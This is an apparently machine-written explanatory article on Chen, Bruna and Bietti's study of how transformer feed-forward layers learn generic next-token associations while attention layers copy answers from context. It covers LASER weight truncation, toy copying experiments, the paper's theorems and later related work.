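# Chen, Bruna and Bietti on Distributional Associations and In-Context Reasoning in Transformers

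## The question, the truncation method and the two versions of the paper

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, study how transformer language models, the neural networks behind most current chatbots, divide the work of predicting text between two kinds of layer. Their opening example is the unfinished sentence "John gave a book to". A model can guess "the" from the last word alone, because "to the" is common in English. If someone called Mary appears earlier in the text, "Mary" may be the better guess, but the model has to get that name from the context.

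Chen and colleagues argue that a transformer's feed-forward layers learn early in training to predict words like "the", while its attention layers learn to predict words like "Mary". In practice, this implies that cutting down certain feed-forward weights may shift a model away from "the" and towards the name, an idea that gave the paper its first title.

### How a transformer predicts the next word

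A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers in its matrices) step by step, so that the token that came next in the training text gets a higher probability.

In the model, each position in the text has its own vector, which starts as an encoding of the token at that position. Each layer adds its output to this vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. A final matrix converts the sum at the last position into the scores. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can measure how much one layer alone raises the score of "the" or of "Mary".

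An attention layer moves information between positions. If xᵢ is the vector at position i, K the key-query matrix and V the value matrix, the layer computes a match score xᵢᵀKxⱼ between position i and each position j ≤ i, and a softmax turns these scores into weights. The layer then adds the weighted sum of the vectors Vxⱼ to xᵢ. So K determines how much weight each position gets, and V determines what information is moved. Most models run several of these units, called heads, in parallel in each attention layer.

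A feed-forward layer, or MLP, works on only one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by an input matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, multiplies by an output matrix and adds the result back to the original vector. That vector may already contain information that earlier attention layers brought in from other positions. Elhage and colleagues describe the limiting case, a model with no layers between encoding and scoring. Such a model can predict the next token only from the present one, so the best it can do is reproduce bigram statistics, or how often one token follows another.

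Predicting "Mary" requires attention. The simplest well-understood mechanism for using the context is the induction head, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examined in models of many sizes. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". It needs two heads in different layers. The first copies into each position some information about the previous token, so the position of "sat" also carries information about "cat". The second head, working from the final "cat", attends to the position that carries this information and copies its token, "sat", to the output. The rule works for any two tokens, unlike a stored table of word pairs.

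### The copying task behind the paper

The paper takes most of its materials from two earlier works. In one of them, *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) built an artificial task that needs both kinds of prediction. They generated sequences of characters from the bigram statistics of a small Shakespeare corpus with 65 distinct characters, but made an exception for a few trigger tokens. They followed each trigger with an output token that they drew anew for each sequence and kept fixed within it. A model can learn the ordinary transitions once and use them in every sequence, but it can find the right token after a trigger only by looking back at what followed that trigger earlier in the sequence.

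A two-layer transformer got over 99 percent of these repeat predictions right when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95 percent when they varied. A one-layer model got about 55 percent right. Bietti and colleagues followed a simplified two-layer model through training and found that it learned the bigrams before the induction head. Early in training, the predictions of its feed-forward matrix alone moved quickly towards the bigram table.

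They also described weight matrices as associative memories, an idea Chen and colleagues rely on. Suppose u is the vector for "to" and v is the output vector for "the". Adding the product αvuᵀ to a matrix, where the number α is the strength of the stored pair, makes the matrix return αv when given u and close to zero when given a vector perpendicular to u. One matrix can hold many pairs if the vectors are nearly perpendicular, as random vectors in high dimensions are.

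The 2023 task has no equivalent of the competition between "the" and "Mary", because a trigger never has a stock continuation that competes with the token from the context. Chen and colleagues reuse the task but add such a continuation by sometimes putting a fixed generic token after the trigger in place of the right answer.

### Low-rank truncation

The other source is a method for removing part of a weight matrix. It rests on the singular value decomposition, which expresses any matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

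W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The vectors u are unit vectors perpendicular to one another, and so are the vectors v. The singular values σ are never negative and are in descending order. Each piece maps one input direction v to one output direction u, with strength σ. The rank of the matrix is the number of pieces with nonzero σ. Low-rank truncation keeps the first few pieces and drops the rest. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, no matrix of the same or lower rank is closer to W than the truncated one, when the error is measured by the most it can stretch a unit vector.

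A two-by-two matrix is enough to see how this can change a prediction:

```
| 8  -3 |     | 8   0 |     | 0  -3 |
| 6   4 |  =  | 6   0 |  +  | 0   4 |
```

The first piece on the right has singular value 10 and the second has singular value 5. Suppose the top row computes the score of "Mary", the bottom row computes the score of "the", and the input is the vector (1, 1). The full matrix gives "Mary" 8 − 3 = 5 and "the" 6 + 4 = 10, so "the" scores higher. Truncation to rank one leaves only the first piece, which gives "Mary" 8 and "the" 6, so "Mary" scores higher. If the labels were swapped, truncation would instead change the top word from "Mary" to "the". The theorem guarantees closeness between matrices but doesn't determine which answers improve, so experiments are needed to find out whether the weaker pieces of a trained matrix favour generic words.

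### LASER

In December 2023, Sharma, Ash and Misra ran that experiment in *The Truth is in There*. Their method, Layer-Selective Rank Reduction (LASER), replaces a chosen matrix in a trained model with a low-rank version, without further training. Each replacement has three settings: the type of matrix, the layer, and ρ, the fraction of the maximum rank to keep. The user tries many combinations on part of a test set and applies the most accurate one to the remaining questions.

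The best-known result is for GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. Truncating a single matrix raised its accuracy from 13.3 to 24.1 percent on CounterFact, a set of factual prompts with one-word answers. The table gives GPT-J's results on all eight tests. Sharma and colleagues used 20 percent of the questions to choose the settings and measured accuracy on the other 80 percent. The chosen matrix was always the input matrix of a feed-forward layer. GPT-J's layers are numbered 0 to 27.

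| Test | What the model has to do | Before | After | Layer | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | complete a fact | 13.1% | 24.0% | 27 | 0.01 |
| BigBench WikidataQA | complete a fact | 51.8% | 65.9% | 27 | 0.01 |
| Bias in Bios, gender | give the gender of a person from a short biography | 70.9% | 97.5% | 14 | 0.01 |
| Bias in Bios, profession | give the profession from the biography | 75.6% | 82.1% | 18 | 0.01 |
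| FEVER | judge a claim true or false | 50.2% | 56.2% | 24 | 0.01 |
| BigBench epistemic reasoning | judge whether one statement about beliefs follows from another | 37.1% | 38.3% | 26 | 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | judge answers to questions that invite common falsehoods | 54.9% | 55.6% | 7 | 0.8 |
| HotPotQA | answer questions with longer answers | 19.6% | 19.5% | 27 | 0.1 |

The gains are large on some tests and absent on others. Six of the eight cuts leave only 1 percent of the maximum rank, and most of the chosen layers are late. For these runs Sharma and colleagues searched only the feed-forward matrices, so the table cannot show that feed-forward layers are a better target than attention layers. Their fuller sweep of GPT-J on CounterFact compared both. Removing much of the rank of attention matrices did little harm and brought little benefit, while truncating feed-forward layers made the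 model worse in early layers and better from around layer 20. This is good evidence, but only for one model on one test. Llama 2 and RoBERTa, the other two language models in the study, also improved on most of the tests, though each gained only 2 points on CounterFact.

Truncating an input matrix slightly raised GPT-J's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 4.8 to 5.0. One would expect some increase if the discarded pieces help to predict common words, since the next word in ordinary text is very often "the".

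For Chen and colleagues, the most suggestive finding concerns the model's wrong answers. On questions that GPT-J got right only after truncation, the full model had often produced "a", "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the weaker pieces of the matrix, which LASER discards, the model produced either frequent words like these or wrong answers of the right type, such as the wrong language when the question asked for one. They conjectured that the matrix holds several conflicting answers, and that this conflict results in a generic word. They left open why the weaker pieces gather such noise during training and why the effect belongs to late feed-forward layers.

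Chen and colleagues interpret the same observation differently. On their account, the model has learned to predict "the" because the word tends to follow words like "in" and "to", so the prediction need not be left over from a clash.

### Two definitions

Chen and colleagues define a distributional association as a prediction that depends only on the last token, as in a bigram model, and in-context reasoning as a prediction that depends on several tokens, which may be far apart in the context. They concede that reasoning and memorisation are hard to separate and offer the distinction as a simplification.

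The word "reasoning" in the paper's titles should be understood in a very weak sense, which includes copying a token that appeared earlier. It also includes completing "Paul Citroen is a native speaker of" with "Dutch", which most people would call remembering a fact. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that one could see this as an association, but they class it as reasoning because the model must combine the subject with the relation, whereas a bigram model, which uses only "of", might well produce "the".

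The definitions also imply half of the division of labour. A feed-forward layer processes each position separately, so a prediction that depends on distant tokens must involve attention. But an attention layer could also learn "to the", so the substantive claim is that feed-forward layers usually learn such associations first in training.

Chen and colleagues say they restrict distributional associations to the last token mainly for convenience. The definition could extend to the residual stream at the last token's position, where attention heads that attend to fixed distances may already have added the preceding words, so short phrases would count as well as word pairs. This extension is reasonable for a real model, whose late feed-forward layers never receive a bare token, but it needs a limit. By the last layer, the residual stream at that position contains everything the model will use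 for its prediction, including "Mary", and a definition that included all of it would no longer distinguish distributional associations from in-context reasoning.

### From the first version to the second

The paper appeared in June 2024 as *How Truncating Weights Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024), and the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) lists it under that title among its HiLD workshop papers. This version focuses on explaining why removing weights with LASER helps. It begins with Pythia, a family of openly available models with checkpoints saved during training, and then uses small artificial models to explain the effect. It still uses the term "global associations" for predictions like "the".

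Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2025) published the revised paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) under its present title. This version begins with the different roles of feed-forward and attention layers and moves Pythia to the end as a check on larger models. The first version had a theorem about what feed-forward and value matrices learn in the first training step, but only an informal account of how attention comes to avoid the generic token. The second version adds a theorem on that point. It also adds a test on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and moves a toy memory model from its own section to an appendix.

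Truncation itself has a smaller role in the second version. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues call it "simply a way to verify our claims". The paper can therefore use truncation to study where a model stores its associations, removing part of a feed-forward layer to see whether the generic word loses probability while the answer from the context gains it. It does not have to account for the results in the table above, including the gains from a middle layer and the missing gain on HotPotQA, as an explanation of LASER would.

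## Experiments on small transformers trained from scratch

Chen and colleagues first tested their account on small transformers, where they could fully control the training data. They used Bietti and colleagues' copying task and added the generic token as a competing answer to the right one.

### The noisy in-context recall task

The vocabulary has 65 ordinary tokens, which are the characters of the Shakespeare corpus that Bietti and colleagues used, and one generic token. One ordinary token serves as the trigger in every sequence. The procedure for generating a sequence is:

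1. Draw a correct answer at random from the 65 ordinary tokens. It applies to this sequence only.
2. Draw the first token from the Shakespeare character frequencies and each later token from the bigram statistics, given the token before it. After a trigger, ignore these statistics and write the generic token with probability α or the correct answer with probability 1 − α.
3. Make the last token of the context a trigger, and draw the token the model has to predict by the same rule.

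Suppose the trigger is "t", the generic token is "#" and the correct answer for this sequence is "k". A short sequence could be:

```
s o t k i n t # h e t k a t
```

The next token is then "k" with probability 1 − α and "#" with probability α. In another sequence the correct answer might be "w", but the generic token would still be "#". A model can therefore learn the pair "t #" during training, but it has to find "k" in the context.

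The main model has two blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. Its vectors have 256 entries and its contexts have 256 tokens. Chen and colleagues fixed the token encodings and output vectors at random values. They trained everything else for about 2,000 steps of plain stochastic gradient descent, with 512 sequences per step. Only the prediction after the final trigger counted towards the training loss.

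Chen, Bruna and Bietti set α to 0.5 in training and say that other values gave similar results. In testing they set it to 0, to measure how much probability the model gives the correct answer. This also removes the generic token from the test contexts, so every trigger there is followed by the correct answer.

### What the trained model predicts

After about five steps, the model almost always predicts the generic token. The fraction of such predictions then falls to about half as the model learns to copy.

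The early peak is unsurprising, because the task strongly favours learning the generic token first. A model that can't yet copy does best by always guessing the generic token, which is right half the time, while any particular ordinary token is right less than 1 percent of the time. The next section discusses why the feed-forward layer in particular learns it.

The main result comes from removing the second feed-forward layer after training, without retraining the rest of the model. The full model gives the generic token a probability of about 0.5, as expected, since half of the training targets were that token. Without the layer, the model gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.98. The attention layers had therefore learned to copy almost perfectly despite those targets, but the feed-forward layer kept this from showing in the full model's output.

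The attention patterns fit this result. When the context does contain generic tokens, the second attention layer attends from the final trigger to the correct answers that followed some earlier triggers, but not to the generic tokens that followed others. In the example above, it would attend to the two "k"s but not to "#".

A model trained on clean data, by contrast, at first attends to whatever follows a trigger. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned such a model on noisy data, its attention also came to skip the generic token. After about five steps of fine-tuning, this model too almost always predicted the generic token, then settled to predicting it about half the time. The model could already find the answer by copying, so a lack of that ability can't explain why the generic token outscored the answer for a few steps.

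### How the components work together

Chen and colleagues describe how an induction head that also avoids the generic token would produce this behaviour.

In the example, the positions of "k" and "#" after a trigger both encode that the previous token was the trigger, so an ordinary induction head would attend to both.

Here, the second layer's key-query matrix also lowers the match scores of positions that hold the generic token. Most of the attention therefore goes to "k", and the second value matrix turns the encoding of "k" into a higher output score for "k". The second feed-forward layer's input still contains the encoding of the final trigger, and this layer raises the score of "#".

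To illustrate how the two contributions combine, suppose attention gives "k" a score of 8 and the other 65 tokens a score of 0. The softmax then gives "k" a probability of e⁸/(e⁸ + 65), or about 0.98. If the feed-forward layer adds 8 to the score of "#", "k" and "#" each get about 0.49. Removing the feed-forward layer returns the probability of "k" to about 0.98.

Measurements of the trained weights support several steps of this description. The first attention layer attends to the previous token. The second value matrix maps each ordinary token, but not the generic token, to a high score for itself. When Chen and colleagues trained a model with five triggers instead of one, the second layer's matching scores were high only for those five tokens.

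### A bigram or a constant push?

The experiment leaves open what exactly the second feed-forward layer has learned. The last input token is always a trigger, and the loss counts only the prediction at that position. Because this is the model's final layer, its outputs at earlier positions can't affect that prediction. Training therefore uses only the layer's outputs on vectors that contain the trigger, and never penalizes it for promoting the generic token after other tokens.

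A layer that had learned to predict the generic token "#" after the trigger t would do well under these conditions, but so would one that raised the score of "#" regardless of its input. Chen and colleagues fed the layer the encoding of each token in turn and found a high score for "#" every time. They note that this agrees with their description, which requires a high score when the input is the trigger, but it agrees at least as well with a layer that raises the score for every input.

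The difference between storing a bigram and always favouring one token matters because the paper defines a distributional association as a prediction that depends on the last token. English speakers often say "the" after "to" but rarely after "the", and a layer that favours "the" equally after every token could not capture that. The experiment is strong evidence that this feed-forward layer favours the generic token without using the context. Showing that the layer stores a bigram would also require training and testing the model on predictions after ordinary tokens.

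### Other architectures

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with simpler feed-forward layers. In the table, "nonlinear" means the standard design with two matrices and a nonlinear function between them, and "linear" means a single matrix.

| First feed-forward layer | Second feed-forward layer | Effect of removing the first | Effect of removing the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| nonlinear | nonlinear | predicts the generic token with high probability | correct answer rises to about 0.98 |
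| nonlinear | linear | improves correct predictions, with the lower test loss | improves correct predictions |
| linear | nonlinear | predicts the generic token more | improves correct predictions |

The first row is the main model. Its first feed-forward layer has no role in the mechanism described above, but without it the model mostly predicts the generic token. The second attention layer has most likely come to rely on the first feed-forward layer's output, so removing that layer breaks the copying and leaves the push towards the generic token in place. Removing feed-forward weights can therefore have opposite effects in two layers of the same model.

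In the second row, removing either feed-forward layer helps, and removing the first helps more. When the second layer is linear, the first seems to store more of the generic association. This still fits the claim that feed-forward layers store such associations, but the last one isn't always the best to remove.

The most difficult case for the claim is a model with no feed-forward layers, where only attention can learn the generic token. Chen and colleagues truncated one factor of the first layer's value matrix in this model. Keeping 5 percent of the factor's maximum rank, which is at most 12 directions at this model width, slightly improved the correct predictions. Keeping 1 percent, or at most 2 directions, destroyed the model's performance. They infer that the matrix may hold both the generic association and directions the model needs for copying, so truncation can't separate the two cleanly.

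Attention can therefore learn the association when necessary. The 2024 version of the paper lists as an open question whether attention stores such associations more widely, for example in attention sinks, which are positions that receive a lot of attention whatever their content.

### A harder copying task

The main task needs only one kind of lookup. For a harder test, Chen and colleagues built an artificial version of indirect object identification, in which a model must work out that "Mary" should receive the drink because "John" has appeared twice.

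Each sequence has a correct answer and a distractor, both of which vary between sequences. The trigger appears three times at random places in the context, followed once by the correct answer and twice by the distractor. The context ends with another trigger, and the next token is the correct answer with probability 1 − α or the generic token with probability α. For example, if the trigger is "t", the correct answer "m" and the distractor "k", a sequence could contain "t k", "t m" and "t k" before the final "t". Copying the token that most often followed the trigger would give "k", so the model has to compare how often each candidate appeared.

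Chen and colleagues trained models with three to seven layers on this task using stochastic gradient descent. Removing the last feed-forward layer improved test accuracy at every depth. The effect is therefore not limited to two-layer models or to simple copying. However, these sequences also always end in a trigger, so the experiment still does not settle whether the push is constant.

They also trained models with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight and is much closer to what developers use for large models. In these models, they truncated the last feed-forward layer's input matrix to 1 percent of its maximum rank instead of removing the layer. This helped the models with three and four layers. The five-layer model failed to converge, so the evidence for deeper models comes only from plain gradient descent. They suggest the failure may be because their architecture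 has no normalisation, a standard step that keeps the vectors at a stable scale.

### Later studies of the division of labour

The closest follow-up is *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning* by Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang (2025). They changed the recall task to allow several triggers and required every context to contain the correct answer after its trigger at least once. They find that, with enough training, the feed-forward layer predicts the generic token and attention predicts the correct answer. But their proofs assume a lot of structure. In the noiseless case, they switch off the feed-forward layer, choose the form of the attention matrices in advance and train only the strength of each stored trigger. They also show that gradient descent on an unrestricted key-query matrix can lead to a different solution.

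Removing a layer after training shows what the finished model relies on, but another layer might have learned the same job if the removed one had been frozen during training. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, tested this by freezing parts of a transformer at their random starting values and training the rest. One variant had frozen feed-forward layers. Another had frozen key-query weights, though its attention still depended on the input. A third had random attention weights that did not depend on the input.

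Dong and colleagues trained these models on two tasks that require looking back through the context and on a memorisation task with about 262,000 arbitrary pairs. In the retrieval task, the model sees up to 30 pairs of tokens and must give the partner of one of them. In the multi-step task, it must find what followed a token, then what followed that token, and so on. The last column gives log perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better. They do not report this figure for frozen feed-forward layers.

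| Model | Retrieval | Multi-step copying | Memorisation | Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fully trained | 100% | 99.99% | 100% | 2.78 |
| frozen feed-forward layers | 100% | 99.89% | 19% | – |
| frozen key-query weights | 97.01% | 96.73% | 69% | 3.07 |
| fixed random attention | 11.24% | 48.58% | 67% | 3.73 |

Freezing the feed-forward layers hardly affected copying but cut memorisation to 19 percent, while fixing the attention pattern ruined retrieval and did less damage to memorisation. These results are good independent evidence for a division of labour between feed-forward layers and attention. Part of the drop in memorisation comes from halving the number of trainable weights. But the model with frozen feed-forward layers also stored only 1.13 bits per trainable weight, against 2.98 in the full model, so size can't be the whole explanation.

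The third row shows that copying needs attention weights that respond to the input, but the other weights can adapt to random key-query matrices, so those matrices don't have to be trained. Similarly, *Fixed Universal Transformers* (2026) includes small models that do well on a two-step copying task with random, frozen feed-forward layers. On some tasks, attention learns very little. In *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026), freezing the attention weights made almost no difference to classifiers trained from scratch, except on Pathfinder, a test of whether a line connects two points in an image. Freezing the feed-forward layers as well usually lowered performance.

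Feed-forward layers can store much richer information than a word pair. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained one-layer transformers to memorise sequences of 100 random bits. Halfway through training they replaced all the sequences with new ones, and the models forgot the old set. The researchers then combined the new attention weights with the feed-forward weights they had saved before the switch. The combined model recalled the old sequences at above-chance accuracy, so at least part of the memory was in the feed-forward weights.

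The last bit of such a sequence is almost no help in predicting the next bit. To recall it, the model must recognise the sequence from many earlier bits, and Nguyen and colleagues found that the attention output carries this information. Chen and colleagues define a prediction that depends on many earlier tokens as in-context reasoning, but here the prediction also depends on what the feed-forward layer has memorised. Their two categories of prediction therefore don't correspond neatly to the two kinds of layer.

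The division can also depend on the design of the feed-forward layer. Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, trained one-layer transformers to add 7 to three-digit numbers. Some had an ordinary feed-forward layer, and others had a mixture of experts, which splits the layer into several smaller networks and sends each token to only one of them. The two kinds had nearly the same total number of weights, and all the models learned the task. When the researchers removed the feed-forward layer, the ordinary model got 12 percent of the digits right, close to chance, while the mixture-of-experts model got 44 percent. Attention was doing more of the computation in the mixture-of-experts model.

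Sending tokens to experts at random gave 49 percent, so the shift did not depend on the experts learning to specialise. The mixture-of-experts layer could learn the task with attention frozen at random values, so the shift did not come from a lack of ability in that layer either. The effect was small on modular addition and absent on a counting task, and Smithline and Mascioli do not claim that its size carries over to large language models.

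## What the theorems prove about where associations are stored

The experiments show that the last feed-forward layer learns to promote the generic token, but not why this happens in that layer in particular. Chen and colleagues offer an explanation in three theorems about much simpler models. Theorem 1 covers the first step of training, Theorem 2 follows the attention weights beyond that step, and Theorem 3 concerns a single matrix that has to store all the associations.

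### The simplified model

The first two theorems use a model that runs one attention layer and one feed-forward layer in parallel and adds their outputs to get the scores. The feed-forward layer is a single matrix F, which acts on the vector at the last position. The attention layer has a key-query matrix K and a value matrix V.

Chen and colleagues build in the previous-token information that an induction head needs. The vector at each position is the encoding of the current token plus a separate encoding of the token before it. All encodings are orthonormal (they have length one and are perpendicular to one another) and stay fixed during training. F, K and V start at zero.

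The task is noisy recall with N ordinary tokens and contexts of T tokens, except that ordinary tokens now follow one another uniformly at random.

### Theorem 1: the first gradient step

While all weights are zero, the model gives every token a probability of 1/(N+1). Suppose a matrix W receives the input vector x, the next token is y, and uₖ is the output vector of token k. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η then changes W by

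ΔW = η Σₖ (1[y = k] − 1/(N+1)) uₖxᵀ

where 1[y = k] is 1 if k is the next token and 0 otherwise. With many training sequences, the change is the average of this expression.

For the feed-forward matrix, x always contains the trigger's encoding. The average step therefore raises the score of the generic token after a trigger by η(α − 1/(N+1)). The correct answer differs between sequences, so each ordinary token's score changes by only η((1 − α)/N − 1/(N+1)). The generic token's margin is the difference, η(α − (1 − α)/N), or roughly ηα.

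For the value matrix, x is an average over the whole context, because attention is uniform while K is zero. This average weights each token's encoding by about 1/N. On a new sequence, the size of the layer's response depends on the overlap between the old average and the new one. This overlap is about N × 1/N² = 1/N, so the margin is only about ηα/N.

With N = 65, α = 0.5 and η = 1, the feed-forward margin is about 0.49 and the attention margin is about 0.008. The proof includes only the current-token encodings. Adding the previous-token encodings would roughly double the attention margin, but it would still be about 30 times smaller than the feed-forward margin.

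The feed-forward layer learns faster because its input is the same in every example, while the contexts vary. The gap in learning speed would be smaller in text where a few common words fill much of every context, because those contexts overlap more.

In this model, the stored association is a true bigram. The matrix F responds strongly to the trigger and hardly at all to other tokens, whose encodings are perpendicular to the trigger's. In the main experiment, by contrast, the feed-forward layer promoted the generic token after every input.

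### Is gradient noise the reason?

With only m training sequences, the margins will differ somewhat from these averages. Theorem 1 bounds the difference. With probability 1 − δ, and writing ℓ for ln(2(N+1)/δ), it is at most of the order of:

- **Feed-forward:** η√(ℓ/m)
- **Attention:** η(√((1/(TN) + 1/N²)ℓ/m) + ℓ/m)

The feed-forward margin is large enough that the number of sequences needed to detect it barely depends on N. For attention, the term ℓ/m falls below the margin of α/N only once m exceeds roughly N, ignoring logarithms. Chen and colleagues identify gradient noise as a key factor in why feed-forward layers and attention learn different associations.

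However, these are upper bounds. About N sequences are enough for attention, but fewer may be enough too. The term ℓ/m comes from an inequality that allows for the most extreme contexts, which almost never occur, such as one made up almost entirely of a single token.

The variances in the proof suggest a much smaller difference. For N = 65, T = 256 and α = 0.5, one sequence's contribution to the relevant entry of F has a standard deviation about equal to its mean, while for V the standard deviation is about 1.2 times the mean. Averaging over 512 sequences reduces the noise to about 4 percent of the signal for F and 5 percent for V. At the scale of the main experiment, the two layers therefore differ mostly in the size of the signal. Noise matters more when the vocabulary is much larger than the context. With 50,000 equally common tokens and a context of 2,000, the same formula gives a standard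 deviation of about seven times the mean for V.

If the result depends on the size of the signal, it also depends on the learning rates. Chen and colleagues note that V could reliably predict the generic token too, given enough sequences and a learning rate about N times larger. Some optimisers partly have this effect because they rescale their updates. If an optimiser scaled the updates to F and V to the same overall size, the feed-forward layer's margin would be about √N times V's instead of about N times, or 8 times instead of 65.

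Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, show how much the optimiser can affect the number of associations stored in the first training step. They compare stochastic gradient descent with Muon, which makes the singular values of each update roughly equal. In their model, one matrix of width d stores pairs of tokens. If the frequency of the i-th most common pair is proportional to i^(−1.5), one step of gradient descent stores about d^(1/3) pairs, while one step of Muon stores about d^(4/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Their model has no attention layer, so it cannot show which layer would learn the generic token first under Muon.

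### Theorem 2: how attention comes to avoid the generic token

Theorem 2 divides training into three phases.

1. **The feed-forward matrix learns the generic token.** Its score rises until the model gives it probability α. For N = 65 and α = 0.5, this happens at a score of about ln 65 = 4.17, if the other scores stay near zero. The number of steps is proportional to 1/η.
2. **The value matrix learns to copy.** The generic token's probability is now right on average, so it no longer dominates the gradient. What remains is a difference in frequency: the correct answer appears about (2 − α)T/N times in its context, because it also follows triggers, while other ordinary tokens appear about T/N times. V therefore learns to raise the score of every ordinary token in the context, by an amount of order η/N² per step.
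3. **The key-query matrix learns where to attend.** Positions just after a trigger often contain the correct answer, so K raises their match scores. Among these positions, it favours those that hold the correct answer over those that hold the generic token, which gives no information about the answer.

The last preference is very small. Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient favours the correct answer by at least (1 − α)²β₂/N², where β₂ measures what V has learned in the t₂ steps of phase two and is of order ηt₂/N². For a fixed learning rate and number of steps, the advantage is of order N⁻⁴, which is about 0.00000006 for N = 65. Match scores must differ by 2.3 for one position to get ten times as much attention as another. The theorem gives the direction in which attention starts to move, but not the sharp attention pattern in the experiments, which must develop over many further steps.

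The proof also assumes that the data is infinite and that the feed-forward layer keeps the generic token's probability at exactly α after phase one. It requires α to be at most 1.5 − √5/2 (about 0.38), but the main experiment uses 0.5.

This limit on α comes from the first training step, which changes the entries of V that copy a token to itself by η(1 − 3α + α²)/N². At α = 0.5 this is −0.25η/N², so copying at first becomes slightly weaker. But the frequencies in phase two imply a change of (1 − α)²η/N² per step, which is +0.25η/N² at α = 0.5 and positive for every α below 1. A long enough second phase should therefore offset the initial weakening. The limit is probably a weakness of the proof, since attention learned to copy at α = 0.5 in the experiment.

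A separate argument in the paper's appendix covers an earlier stage, when the model still gives the generic token too little probability. By then V has begun to promote this token too, but less strongly from positions that hold the generic token itself, because that token is rarer in the contexts than an ordinary token. K then shifts attention from those positions to ones that raise the generic token's score more.

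Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this result reverses if the generic token is more frequent than the others. That is a serious limitation for English, where "the" is the most common word. The reasoning for phase three does not depend on rarity in the same way, but their proof covers only data in which the generic token is rare.

### Theorem 3: one matrix for both associations

Without a feed-forward layer, the attention weights also have to store the generic association. Chen and colleagues study this case with a linear associative memory, a single matrix W that turns an input token's vector into scores. For each of N input tokens, the correct output is that token itself with probability 1 − α and the generic token with probability α.

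This matrix stands in for a value matrix after attention has selected the correct token. Both outputs depend on one input token, so the model involves no in-context reasoning in the paper's sense. The model tests whether truncation can separate two patterns in the same matrix.

Theorem 3 covers N = 2 and α between 0.2 and 0.4, with orthonormal vectors and zero initial weights. It describes gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. Throughout training, the matrix has the form

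W = β₁(1, −1, 0)ᵀ(1, −1) + β₂(1, 1, −2)ᵀ(1, 1)

The three outputs are token 1, token 2 and the generic token. The first piece distinguishes the two inputs, while the second treats them alike and determines how much weight the generic token gets.

Take α = 0.3, β₁ = 3 and β₂ = −0.718. The singular values are 6 and about 2.5, so truncation to rank one removes the second piece. For input token 1, the results are:

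| | Correct token | Other ordinary token | Generic token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, full matrix | 2.28 | −3.72 | 1.44 |
| Probability, full matrix | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Score, rank one | 3.00 | −3.00 | 0.00 |
| Probability, rank one | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The full matrix reproduces the noisy training data, so the generic token's probability stays at α as training time t grows. The truncated matrix mostly gives the correct token, and the generic token's probability falls towards zero in proportion to 1/√t.

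Chen and colleagues also ran experiments with N = 3, α = 0.03 and random vectors of 8 or 12 dimensions. Over 20 runs, removing the weakest of the three pieces usually made the loss on clean data much lower than the full model's. The results were more stable with 12 dimensions, where random vectors are closer to perpendicular.

### What happens with more tokens

The theorem stops at N = 2, but the same symmetric model can be solved for any N. The following calculation is not in the paper.

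By symmetry, each input gives a score a to the correct token, b to every other ordinary token and c to the generic token. Gradient steps starting from zero keep the sum of the scores over all tokens at zero, so a + (N − 1)b + c = 0.

The singular values of W follow from two kinds of input direction:

- **Directions whose entries sum to zero** distinguish the tokens. There are N − 1 of them, and W stretches each by a − b.
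- **The direction (1, …, 1)/√N** treats all tokens alike. W gives each ordinary token a score of −c/√N and the generic token c√N. The length of this output is √(c² + Nc²) = |c|√(N+1), which is the singular value of the noise direction.

Late in training, a − b grows without limit, while a − c settles at ln((1 − α)/α). For large a − b, therefore, c is close to a, and the zero-sum condition gives c ≈ (N − 1)(a − b)/(N + 1). The noise direction's singular value divided by the others then tends to

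(N − 1)/√(N + 1)

This ratio is 0.58 for N = 2, 1 for N = 3, 1.34 for N = 4 and 7.9 for N = 65. From N = 4 on, the noise still occupies a single direction, but that direction is the strongest piece, so ordinary low-rank truncation keeps it and discards the pieces that identify the correct token. For example, with N = 4, α = 0.3 and a − b = 6, the rank-one matrix gives the generic token a probability of 0.91. Removing only the strongest piece would instead give the correct token a probability of 0.98.

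Chen and colleagues caution that when N is large, whether the noise direction has the smallest singular value depends on α; this holds early in training. After the first step, a − b is proportional to 1 − α and c to α − 1/(N+1), so the noise direction is the weakest when α is below 1/√(N+1), or 0.12 for N = 65. Late in training, the ratio no longer depends on α. With a rare generic token, truncation could therefore remove the noise early in training but keep it later.

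The theorem proves that truncation can separate the two associations in a very small case. It does not by itself explain why truncation would help a language model with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

### Overlapping vectors and limited data

Orthonormal encodings need at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, and language models have far fewer. They also limit storage. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) shows that a d-by-d matrix can store only d pairs if the vectors are orthonormal, but d² pairs, up to logarithmic factors, if they are random and overlap slightly.

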